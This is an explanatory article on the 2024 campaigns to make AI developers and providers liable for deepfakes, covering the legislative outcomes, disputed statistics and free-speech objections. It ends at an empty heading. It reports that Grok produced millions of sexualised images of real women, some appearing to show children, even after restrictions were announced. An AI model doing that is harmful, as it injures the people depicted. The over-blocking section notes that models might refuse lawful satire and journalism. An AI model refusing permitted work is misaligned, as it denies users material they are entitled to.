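# ControlAI's 2024 campaign to ban deepfakes, the "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain" letter, and their critics

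## What the campaign and the open letter asked for

A deepfake is an AI-generated voice, image or video that a reasonable person would take for real. Most deepfake videos online are pornographic and show women who never agreed to them, which makes them a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude images of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent). Others are used for fraud or political deception. Early in 2024, campaigners in Britain and the United States asked governments for laws that would reach well beyond the people who make and post such material. The advocacy group ControlAI wanted liability for every company whose work a deepfake depends on, from the developer of the AI model to the firm that rents out the computers. The Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch organised an open letter, dated 21 February 2024, that made similar demands. Both texts are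 titled "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain", but they have different authors and would have produced different laws on several points.

### Who organised what

ControlAI works mainly on the risk that AI systems more intelligent than humanity could cause human extinction. Its work on deepfakes lasted from December 2023 to June 2024, according to its own account, *Campaign against Deepfakes*. On 31 January, it published a one-page summary of the laws it wanted, *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024). The full proposal, *Combatting deepfakes*, by staff members Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil (2024), followed on 14 February. *Combatting deepfakes* proposed a legal duty for each kind of company involved.

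That same month a coalition called the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes appeared, and both ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute describe themselves as leading it. The institute is a nonprofit best known for its 2023 call for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. On its *Combatting Deepfakes* page, its staff write that "we launched" the campaign, with ControlAI among the supporters. ControlAI writes that it "spearheaded" the coalition. Most of the members came from outside AI risk, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Equality Now and Plan International. The coalition outlived ControlAI's campaign and was still adding members in August 2024, when Cumming (2024) announced two on the institute's behalf in *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign*.

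Critch's letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), is hosted and funded separately from ControlAI's campaign. It is on OpenLetter.net, a petition site owned by Survival & Flourishing Corp. The investor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds that company, as the site discloses beneath the letter. Tallinn also signed the letter, according to Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation*.

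ControlAI helped to spread the letter, but there is no evidence that it wrote it. The press release, PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* (2024), identifies Critch as lead author and lists ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI as groups that promoted the letter through email campaigns. The Center for AI Safety was among those that helped to prepare or promote it. Still, the letter resembles ControlAI's campaign text in more than its title. Both contain the words "Deepfakes are a growing threat to society, and governments must" and call for "obligations throughout the supply chain", phrases that ControlAI had published three weeks earlier. It is not known whether Critch borrowed them or the two groups shared a draft.

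The press release reported more than 300 signatories. Reuters's *'AI godfather', others urge more deepfake regulation in open letter* (Tong, 2024) put the figure at over 400 on the first morning. Two days later it had passed 850, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). A copy of the letter's page from January 2026 shows 1,655. These totals are rough, because the site displays signatures immediately and relies on other signers to check them afterwards. The well-known names are reliable enough: the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and two former presidents of Estonia.

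Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, was removed from the list after publication. Tong reported the removal but gave no reason. The press release still carries a long statement from her that supports criminal penalties for deepfake pornography but does not mention developers' liability.

### The supply chain and the duty at each link

The deepfake supply chain is everyone whose work a deepfake depends on. Miotti and Wasil describe a chain with a few companies at the top that build the models and billions of people at the bottom who could use them. They wanted the law to put pressure on the companies because they thought pursuing individual users alone was hopeless.

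Model developers, who train generative AI models, are at the top of the supply chain. Miotti and Wasil name OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and Midjourney, as well as DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap, whose tools exist for making deepfakes. Developers would have to take reasonable steps to stop their models from producing deepfakes by building in technical safeguards. A developer might weaken its model's ability to make sexual or fraudulent fakes, or train it to refuse requests for them, and would have to show that users could not easily get around these measures. The closest precedent they offer is the satellite-navigation chip, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that it can't be used to guide a missile.

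Developers would also have to guarantee that their training data contained no illegal material. Miotti and Wasil had in mind the case of LAION-5B, a huge image collection that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained child sexual abuse material. The organisation behind LAION-5B withdrew the collection, but no law had required it to.

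The proposal also covers model providers, who give users access to a model whether or not they trained it. Some providers host the model and let people use it only through their own service. OpenAI did this with its image generator DALL-E, so it could log and filter requests and close an abuser's account. Other providers let users download the model or tool itself. If the download includes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can run and alter it without the developer seeing. Under the proposal, a provider would have to monitor its users, detect those trying to make deepfakes and cut them off. Miotti and Wasil list one suitable measure as offering access through an interface, so that the provider can withdraw it, which is not possible with a downloaded model.

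Compute providers, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, rent out machines that others use to train and run models. They would have the same duty as model providers. The comparison is with banks, which must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions.

People who create or spread deepfakes, at the bottom of the chain, would face criminal penalties, and their victims could sue them for damages.

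Miotti and Wasil applied their proposal to real incidents. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden advised them to save their vote for November. Existing election law might have covered the caller, if anyone identified him, but it had no consequences for the company whose software cloned the voice. Under the proposal, that company would face a lawsuit if it had neglected to monitor or verify its users. Miotti and Wasil also considered a New Jersey high school where boys had made sexual deepfakes of more than 30 female classmates. Reports suggested that the girls did not know which boys were responsible or whether the images still existed. The proposed duty on providers would apply even if neither was ever established.

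The legal test for companies is negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, but the proposal as drafted is stricter than that. Companies "must show" that they took precautions, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the injured person has to prove carelessness. The proposal also calls for a "guarantee" about training data, which is more than reasonable care. Miotti and Wasil are inconsistent about how much a safeguard has to achieve. Their executive summary refers to "precluding" a model's ability to make deepfake pornography, but their detailed section refers to techniques that "reduce" it, so a developer could meet the second standard and fail the first.

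### How the letter's demands differ

The letter is much shorter, with three demands and a list of reasons that, as it notes, not every signer need share.

| | ControlAI and Miotti and Wasil | Open letter |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a deepfake | AI-generated voice, image or video, made without consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real | The same, but "non-consensual or grossly misleading" |
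| Satire and other exceptions | "Innocuous" manipulation such as satire, memes or parody | Slight alterations; innocuous entertainment or satire that is easy to recognise as synthetic |
| Fictional children | No separate rule; training data must be free of child sexual abuse material | Full criminalisation of deepfake child pornography, even when the children are fictional |
| Liability of individuals | Creating or spreading deepfakes is a crime; victims can sue | Criminal penalties for those who *knowingly* create harmful deepfakes or *knowingly* help to spread them |
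| Liability of companies | Model developers and model providers; in the paper, compute providers as well | "Software developers and distributors" |
| Test for companies | Reasonable steps, with liability for negligence | Products must not create harmful deepfakes; liability if preventive measures are "too easily circumvented" |

Under ControlAI's definition, a deepfake must depict someone who did not consent. The letter's definition covers material that is non-consensual "or" grossly misleading, so it also includes grossly misleading material made with consent, such as a fake that a politician stages of themselves. The Hill quoted the letter with "and" in place of "or", which would make the letter's definition narrower than ControlAI's, since a deepfake would have to meet both conditions. Either the organisers changed the word after publication or the newspaper misquoted it.

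The letter's rule on fictional children covers a case that ControlAI's definition may not. A child who does not exist cannot refuse consent, so a realistic sexual image of one may not count as a deepfake in ControlAI's sense. The letter is also stricter on satire. It exempts a satirical fake only if people can easily tell that it is synthetic, while ControlAI lists satire among the innocuous uses without that condition. ControlAI's policy page adds that actors could still license their likenesses.

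For companies, the difference is that a court deciding negligence would examine what the developer knew and what precautions it took, while under the letter's third demand it would examine the product. Read literally, that demand would make a careful developer liable if someone found an easy way around the safeguards. This is closer to product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for harm from a defective product, which in many cases does not depend on carelessness. But "too easily" is open to interpretation, and the signatories added that well-designed laws "would not need to be excessively burdensome". Compute providers appear only in the February paper and on the campaign's policy page, not in the letter or ControlAI's January summary.

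The letter also suggests that camera makers and media companies popularise cryptographic seals on genuine photographs and videos, so that anyone could check that a picture was authentic. This request to industry was separate from the three legal demands and had no counterpart in ControlAI's proposal.

### What the campaign achieved in parliaments

ControlAI invited British politicians to sign its *Campaign Statement*. On the same page, it offered them either a draft amendment to an existing bill or a complete draft bill that it had prepared with parliamentary lawyers. It also drafted a bill for the United States, but its list of achievements does not mention anyone introducing it.

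ControlAI says it won the public support of 64 legislators from Westminster and the devolved parliaments. The statement's page lists 63 names, from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Danny Kruger, so the figure holds up. ControlAI describes them as backing its policy, but the statement beside their names is much more general, so it is less clear exactly what they supported. It calls for a ban on deepfakes and for legal liability at every stage from production to dissemination, including for the makers of the technology. It does not mention negligence, cloud companies or training data.

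The group also counts a motion in the Scottish Parliament among its results. On 27 February 2024 the Scottish politics magazine *Holyrood* ran an article that ControlAI had sponsored, *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy* (Toura, 2024), which argued for regulating a small number of AI companies and cloud providers. Two days later Kevin Stewart of the Scottish National Party, who had signed the campaign's statement, lodged the motion. *ControlAI Campaign* (Stewart, 2024) supported the campaign's goals by name and urged the UK Government to consider "holding model developers and computer and service providers liable for negligence". Eighteen other members backed it. In March Pauline McNeill of Scottish Labour lodged a second motion, *Deepfakes and Intimate Image-based Abuse* (McNeill, 2024), which drew 22 supporters. The Parliament passed neither, and its records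 list both as "fallen". Both motions only asked the UK Government to consider legislating, so passing them would not have changed the law.

The campaign came closest to legislation in the House of Lords. On 27 February, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer and another of the 63, put down two amendments to the *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. They proposed offences of making sexual deepfakes and of making deepfakes for fraud. By the time the committee reached them in April, he had added six more, numbered 295A to 295F, which covered the supply chain. These would have required anyone developing software capable of making deepfakes to build in preventive measures, and to take reasonable steps to monitor how others used it and to revoke access on reasonable suspicion of abuse. Cloud companies would have had matching duties. Online platforms would have had to keep out illegal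 deepfakes and the software for making them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would have enforced these duties with notices and fines. The amendments defined a deepfake more broadly than ControlAI did, as a machine-made depiction of an identifiable person or an event that falsely appears authentic, and made no exception for satire.

Clement-Jones's speech on 24 April followed the campaign's arguments closely, and Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Debate* (2024) records him paying tribute to ControlAI. It is not known whether he worked from the group's draft. The Conservative minister, Viscount Camrose, declined to accept the amendments, and Clement-Jones withdrew his.

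Camrose (2024) explained why in a letter to peers on 8 May. He wrote that the government was already introducing an offence of creating sexual deepfakes, and that existing law covered fraud and election interference. The fraud amendment would have allowed convictions based on reasonable grounds for suspicion, whereas the comparable offence in the Fraud Act requires knowledge or intent. He thought that the duties on developers and cloud companies would endanger freedom of expression, and that no technology for identifying AI-generated material had yet proved workable at scale.

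Clement-Jones raised the matter again in the chamber the same day and asked for legal liability for "those who enable the production of deepfakes with software". Camrose replied that the government was not considering a ban on off-the-shelf AI software that people can use to make deepfakes, among other things, but would actively consider moving against "purpose-built criminal tools" (Hansard, 2024). ControlAI's proposal had treated the two kinds of software together.

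## The case for making developers and providers liable

Miotti and Wasil had already argued against Camrose's distinction between ordinary AI software and "purpose-built criminal tools". The UK's *Criminal Justice Bill* of 2023 made toolmakers liable only if they intended people to use their product for intimate images. Miotti and Wasil wrote that a company could escape liability by claiming it meant to help people alter pictures consensually, even if almost none of its users were doing that. A negligence test does not depend on the company's intent.

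### Why supporters want the law to act early

The argument starts from the supply chain, in which a few companies provide the tools that very many people can use to make deepfakes. Some free apps let anyone make one in less than 30 seconds. A regulator can inspect a few companies, but it can't watch everyone with a phone.

The people who make deepfakes are also poor targets for a lawsuit. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, point out that many are anonymous, some are abroad, and those who are teenagers usually cannot afford damages. Action against the websites that host deepfakes comes after the harm has begun. Miotti and Wasil praise the UK's Online Safety Act for making social media companies remove illegal material, but they note that users may share a fake hundreds of thousands of times before anyone detects it.

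A label might stop voters from believing a fake speech, but a pornographic deepfake humiliates the woman it depicts even if it opens with a disclaimer. For sexual deepfakes, prevention is far better than any later remedy, and this is the strongest part of the case for liability.

The companies are the ones who can prevent the harm, and they profit from the technology while others are harmed by it. Some act voluntarily. Miotti and Wasil describe how Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lost its computing resources after researchers found child sexual material there. Their account is about Amazon's cloud, but the article they cite is about a smaller company, OctoML, ending its partnership with Civitai. Either way, no law required anyone to look for the material or to act on it.

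Miotti and Wasil go too far when they call supply-chain regulation "the only effective way" to stop deepfakes, as one of their own cases suggests. In January 2024, more than 100 fake videos of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promoted an investment scam on Facebook. The scammers had spent over $15,000 advertising the videos and had been caught in a similar scam months earlier. Facebook was taking their money, so it was at least as well placed to stop the scam as whoever supplied the video software.

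### The Biden robocall

The fake Biden call to New Hampshire voters shows how the proposal is meant to work. Existing law offered a possible case against only the caller, but under the proposal the voice-cloning company could also be sued if it had been careless.

Miotti and Wasil expected that threat to change how other companies behaved. Voice services would check their customers and keep records of requests. Anyone attempting an impersonation would then either be refused or leave a trail.

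The last step works only if every capable model is hosted and none can be downloaded. Miotti and Wasil assume this when they write, "Malicious users would only be able to access deepfake technology through APIs" (the interfaces through which hosted models take requests). But they also write that software that can make deepfakes cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded it. An impersonator running a good voice model on a laptop would bypass the checks.

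The aftermath supports parts of their account and undercuts others. Within weeks, investigators identified the man behind the call, the political consultant Steve Kramer. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle with the commission. Existing law therefore reached one company in the chain, but not ElevenLabs, whose hosted service had cloned the voice. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible only after the calls had gone out. Better monitoring might have stopped them, which makes this a favourable case for the proposal.

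### Suing developers under existing product law

Miotti and Wasil wanted new legislation. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that American courts could already hold developers liable under the ordinary law on defective products, and that victims should not have to wait for legislators.

The case for liability begins with the reasons other lawsuits fail. A victim can in principle sue the person who made a deepfake for defamation, for portraying her in a false light or for intentionally causing emotional distress. But she has to find that person first, and he has to be able to pay. If she sues the platform, it can invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that this protection does not cover the companies that develop generative models.

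To win a product liability case, the victim would have to show that the product was defective and that its maker owed her a duty of care. Courts often weigh a design's risk against its utility and find it defective if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth the cost. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues compare an image generator without safeguards to a handgun sold to children without a safety catch. They would treat a generator as defective if someone could use it to make sexual deepfakes of real people instantly, anonymously and untraceably.

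They suggest two kinds of safeguard. A company could make sexual images traceable to the user who created them, through registered accounts, stored records or watermarks (signals embedded in the file). It could also keep identifiable people out of such images, for example by accepting only written descriptions, not uploaded photographs. A company that took these precautions would not be liable even if a deepfake got through. This is more lenient than the open letter, which would penalise a developer whose safeguards were "too easily circumvented".

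The duty of care is the easier part to establish. Courts once tended to limit it to the product's buyers, but most now extend it to anyone the maker could foresee being hurt, including bystanders. A schoolgirl depicted in a sexual deepfake may never have used the software, but so many cases have been reported that any developer could foresee her injury.

It is less certain that the law would treat an AI model as a product. An influential American summary of product liability law defines a product as "tangible personal property", which software is not. The European Union settled the matter in 2024 with a directive that covers software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida accepted that a chatbot app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app. A developer could reply that a user chose to make the deepfake and that the app worked as designed.

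The two proposals also conflict over watermarks. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues call watermarking perhaps the leading technology for tracing deepfakes, whereas Miotti and Wasil cite work by a Harvard team to argue that a determined user can always remove a watermark. Records on the provider's servers are harder to evade. Synthesia, a company that makes AI video avatars, keeps a record of every video its customers create. But this again works only if the provider hosts the model.

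Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues doubt that product liability would cover political deepfakes, because of the duty of care and the constitutional protection of political speech. A sexual deepfake has an obvious victim, but one that misleads an electorate harms many people who would struggle to show that they were individually injured. Under product liability, the company that cloned Biden's voice might owe no damages. The paper's authors expect at most a side benefit, since safeguards built for sexual images might also make political fakes easier to trace.

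### Grok and the effect of one company's choices

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, became a test in early 2026 of whether a developer's decisions change the amount of abuse. In late December 2025, the social network X, which xAI owns, had made it easy for users to have Grok edit photographs that other people had posted. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis.

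The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women and found at least 1.8 million over nine days. Neither figure is a count of deepfakes in ControlAI's sense, because some of the people shown may have consented or may not exist.

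On 9 January X restricted Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and the New York Times reported that the number of images then fell sharply. On 14 January X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Grok still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of the first 55 requests when Reuters reporters tested it with photographs of themselves and colleagues. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or similar requests.

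This is good evidence for the supporters' central claim. Abuse rose sharply after one company made it easy and fell after the company made it harder, while competitors showed that refusal was technically possible. It is weaker evidence for regulating developers in particular, because xAI developed the model, provided it and owned the platform. The counts also do not measure how many users moved to other tools after the restrictions.

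The episode also led to a lawsuit based on the design-defect theory. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. Her lawyers alleged that Grok was unreasonably dangerous as designed. xAI countersued, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas.

### Where the campaign's numbers came from

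In 2024 the campaigners had no count like this and relied on a few striking percentages, most of them from companies with something to sell. ControlAI's summary, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, used the figures 400% and 3000%, and the Future of Life Institute repeated them on its campaign page. The open letter cited a 550% rise, according to The Decoder's *AI researchers' open letter demands action on deepfakes before they destroy democracy*, and said that 98% of deepfake videos were pornographic.

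Three of the four figures come from a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, a commercial consumer-security website now called Security Hero. The fourth comes from Onfido, which sells identity checks to banks and other businesses.

| Figure | What it measures | Counts behind it |
|---|---|---|
| "Over 400%" | Growth in new pornographic deepfake videos, 2022 to 2023 | 3,725 to 21,019, a rise of 464% |
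| 550% | Growth in all deepfake videos online, 2019 to 2023 | 14,678 to 95,820 |
| 98% | Pornographic share of deepfake videos in 2023 | Share of the 95,820 |
| 3000% | Growth in deepfake attempts to pass Onfido's identity checks, 2022 to 2023 | A ratio: 31 times as many |

The 2019 count came from another company, Deeptrace, which sold deepfake detection. Comparing it with the 2023 total assumes that both companies searched equally hard and in the same places.

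The Home Security Heroes figures are also hard to reconcile. If the yearly counts and the totals covered the same videos, more than 55,000 would have had to appear in 2020 and 2021. That is an average of about 28,000 a year, more than in 2023. More likely, the yearly counts cover fewer websites. The 464% rise may be accurate for those sites, but it can't be taken as the growth of deepfake pornography as a whole.

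The 3000% figure is an even poorer measure of the amount of harm. A rise from 10 attempts to 310 and a rise from 10,000 to 310,000 are both 3000%. Onfido was measuring attempts to fool its own checks, so the figure also depends on who its customers were and how good it was at spotting fakes. Miotti and Wasil reported it as growth in "deepfake fraud", although the attempts Onfido caught did not defraud anyone.

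They also cite a survey by Regula, another seller of identity checks, in which 79% of business leaders called deepfakes a threat to their business and more than a third of businesses said they had experienced deepfake fraud. The survey was part of a study of what companies gain from investing in identity verification.

The percentages became less reliable as others repeated them. Verdict's *Over 300 global experts urge governments to tackle deepfake threats* gave a 400% rise for 2019 to 2023, pairing one figure with the dates of another. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues date the 464% rise "since 2019" in their abstract but, correctly, "between 2022 and 2023" in their introduction. They also give the pornographic share as 98% in one and 96% in the other.

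The campaign's percentages were poor evidence, but the harm was real and may have been larger than its sources could measure. Counts of videos on public websites leave out still images, private messages and pictures passed around a school, so they would have missed the New Jersey case. Grok's output in 11 days was about 30 times the number of deepfake videos that Home Security Heroes found online in 2023. Still images are much easier to make than videos, and many of Grok's were less explicit than pornography, but the comparison suggests that the 2023 total covered only a small part of the problem.

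### Elections

The warning about elections has held up less well. Miotti and Wasil wrote that deepfakes posed a growing threat to democracy in a year when many major countries would vote. After those elections, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they found that half of the uses were not deceptive and that the deceptive half would have been cheap to produce without AI. They concluded that asking why people want misinformation is more useful than restricting the tools that supply it, which is close to the opposite of ControlAI's approach.

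Their data covers only the cases that came to *WIRED*'s attention, and the number of fakes does not measure their effect on voters. Experts have disputed that effect in court. Ayers was asked to assess the evidence of R. Michael Alvarez, an expert for the defence in a case over political deepfakes in California (*Ayers Declaration, Kohls v. Bonta*). Alvarez had said only that such fakes "may" influence voters, for example by causing confusion and distrust.

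The 2024 findings may also be out of date, since the tools have improved a great deal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says deepfakes play a growing role in American campaigning, especially among Republicans. Its report doesn't count cases, so it can't show whether the pattern of 2024 has changed.

### The dispute over ControlAI's motives

Two years after the campaign, critics within the AI safety community questioned its honesty. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, published on the discussion site LessWrong on 21 February 2026, ControlAI adviser Gabriel Alfour argued that AI safety groups had spent a decade finding reasons not to tell politicians plainly about the risk of human extinction. He included ControlAI's early work in this criticism, writing that it had run short campaigns, including one on deepfakes, "to get things going funding-wise".

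In the comments, one reader said he was glad that ControlAI had stopped focusing on deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, called the campaign misleading because it made deepfakes out to be "a much bigger deal than they are", relied on "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and offered no real arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, since he doubted that its staff really thought deepfakes were so harmful and suspected that their main purpose was to slow down AI. He thought that, extinction risk aside, substantially regulating AI because of deepfakes would fail a cost-benefit test.

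A defender who wrote as one of the campaigners replied that Habryka had looked at a page meant for the general public and ignored the full policy report linked from it. He said that even the public page argued that deepfakes make scams easier, put people into pornography without their consent, and leave anyone with a single photograph online vulnerable. He asked which passages had exaggerated the danger and by how much, and invited Habryka to set out his cost-benefit case.

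Habryka was partly right about the campaign's statistics, which were alarming growth rates reported by companies that sold protection. But he was wrong to say the campaign made no arguments, because its case for acting early in the supply chain doesn't depend on those figures.

The evidence on motive is mixed. Alfour's remark about funding suggests that deepfakes were not ControlAI's first priority, but it doesn't show that anyone was insincere about the harm. In July 2025, months before the dispute, he had listed deepfakes among the things that "should obviously be illegal" in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* The campaign was also open about its wider interest in regulating AI. Miotti and Wasil ended their paper by urging politicians to use deepfake laws to build protections against "ever-evolving threats from AI". They also cited their own earlier proposals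 for an international cap on the computing power used to train AI.

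## Free-speech and privacy objections

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to the campaign's demands is the First Amendment's protection of speech. The judges and lawyers who have applied it to deepfakes mostly examined other laws and bills. They did not address Critch's letter or ControlAI's proposal, but some of the measures they considered were similar.

### Sexual images of children who do not exist

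The letter's first demand was to criminalise deepfake child pornography fully, even when the children are fictional. The US Supreme Court had already struck down a similar law in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). That law, passed by Congress in 1996, extended the federal ban on child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Court reasoned that governments may ban ordinary child pornography because making it involves abusing a child and circulating it prolongs the harm, whereas an image made without a child has no such victim.

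The ruling did not affect obscenity law, which covers material the First Amendment does not protect. Sexual material is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In 2003 Congress banned obscene sexual images of minors and specified that the minor need not exist. Producing or distributing such images was therefore already a federal crime when the letter appeared.

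In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. The prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, tested whether this protection extends to obscene AI-generated images of children. Prosecutors say he installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, used it to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children and sent some to a minor on Instagram.

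On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) wrote that *Stanley* and *Ashcroft* left the court no choice. Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor.

The government had argued that abusers use such images to groom children, that the images make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real material, and that investigators increasingly cannot tell real from fake. Lee answered that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002, as the full opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) shows. The fourth argument is much stronger now than it was in 2002. In a separate concurrence, Lee asked the Supreme Court for new guidance and added, as the government had not,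 that AI-generated images may involve real victims if developers train image generators on photographs of real abuse. The LAION-5B dataset contained such photographs, though nobody has shown that developers wanted them.

Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute also want the Supreme Court to revisit the question. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that AI-generated material on this scale was unimaginable in 2002 and warrants reconsidering the Court's reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Court to clarify the law.

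For now, Congress could not enact the letter's demand in full, because it cannot ban non-obscene images of fictional children or, in the Seventh Circuit, punish someone like Anderegg for keeping obscene ones at home. These limits may not apply to deepfakes of real children. In *Ashcroft*, the Court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects altered pictures of real children, but it noted that they are closer to ordinary child pornography because they affect an actual child.

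### Misleading deepfakes and the California election laws

The letter's second demand was criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates or helps spread harmful deepfakes. Its definition of a deepfake includes "grossly misleading" material, and American law often protects misleading speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal. The government can punish lies in established categories, such as defamation, which damages someone's reputation, or fraud, which usually requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered a loss as a result. Outside those categories, a law that targets speech for its content usually has to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

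A realistic fake video of a riot that never happened could be grossly misleading without defaming or defrauding anyone, since it might show no identifiable person and cost nobody any money. The word "knowingly" narrows the demand only a little, because people who make fakes generally know they are fake. The scope of a ban would depend largely on how legislators defined "harmful".

California's attempt to regulate election deepfakes shows how such a law can fail. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire as "Mr Reagan", posted a video, labelled as parody, in which an AI-generated Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and on 17 September he signed two laws against deceptive election material. Kohls's lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, say in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that he sued within minutes.

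One of the laws, AB 2839, allowed anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content to sue for damages. It covered fakes that a reasonable person would take for authentic and that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez (2025) struck the law down on 29 August. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. It was not a defamation law, because it punished content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and it was not a fraud law, because nobody had to have relied on the fake or suffered an injury. It also penalised fakes that hurt a candidate while allowing fakes that helped one.

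Mendez thought California should have relied on fact-checking and public replies to false claims (counter-speech). He also found the law too vague. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports that California's lawyers could not say whether Kohls's video violated it. The required disclaimer would also have been too large to fit on his videos.

The letter's proposal would avoid some of these faults. It doesn't favour flattering fakes over damaging ones, and it exempts satire that is easy to recognise as synthetic, which probably includes Kohls's video. But it would still restrict speech for being misleading, even if no one relied on it. It would also impose criminal penalties, whereas AB 2839 only allowed lawsuits.

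The second California law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to block deceptive election content. Mendez ruled against it on 5 August 2025 (*Joint Stipulation Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement*, 2025), but on the ground that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms. Congress, unlike a state, could remove that obstacle by changing Section 230. California appealed, and in March 2026 two free-speech groups, FIRE and TechFreedom (2026), filed a brief supporting the decision. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's record of the case lists no ruling on the appeal.

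A milder Montana law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements containing AI-generated material. In September 2026 a federal judge found the law likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

### Companies that block too much

The third demand, liability for developers and distributors, raises a different problem, known as over-blocking. A company that has to pay when a deepfake gets through but loses little by refusing a lawful request will refuse whenever it is unsure. Satirists and journalists would lose material that the law never meant to ban. If a model refuses to make an image, nobody else can see what was blocked.

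In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, the law professor Volokh (2024) argues that the First Amendment protects most AI output because users have a right to receive information and use AI, much as they use cameras, to produce their own speech. He thinks pornographic images of people who did not consent may well be unprotected, and that developers might be liable for them. But a victim would have to show that the developer knew people were using its product this way and failed to take reasonable measures. Those measures must also not "unduly interfere" with the creation of lawful material.

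ControlAI's negligence test is less demanding, since a company can be careless without knowing about the abuse. The letter's test, whether safeguards are "too easily circumvented", doesn't mention the developer's knowledge. Neither proposal requires a court to consider how much lawful material a safeguard would block. In practice, knowledge may be easy to prove once abuse becomes public. xAI could hardly have denied knowing about the abuse after the reports about Grok in January 2026.

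Volokh thinks a private person defamed by a chatbot might win a negligence claim by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the defamation. He is much more doubtful about holding companies liable for carelessly distributing accurate information that criminals then misuse.

For distributors, the closest comparison is the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give people control over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Miotti and Wasil discussed a 2023 draft and called its approach of holding companies liable "essential". The think tank TechFreedom and several academics objected to the 2024 version in *NO FAKES Act, S. 4875* (2024), a letter to the bill's sponsors. Under that version, a website would have to remove an alleged replica after a single report. It would not have to restore the material, even if it later concluded that the report was wrong. Reporting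 would take almost no effort, while the person who posted the material might have to go to court to restore it. Supporters of a politician could therefore use the system to remove genuine but unflattering footage. TechFreedom cited a copyright case involving 117,000 bogus removal claims as evidence that people abuse such systems.

Senators reintroduced the bill in April 2025 and added liability for products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the bill now threatened tools as well as images.

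Over-blocking is a serious objection to rules on political deepfakes, because telling satire from deception often requires context that a filter cannot judge. The objection is much weaker for rules on sexual deepfakes, because little satire or journalism depends on them and Grok's rivals were already refusing requests for them.

### The Take It Down Act

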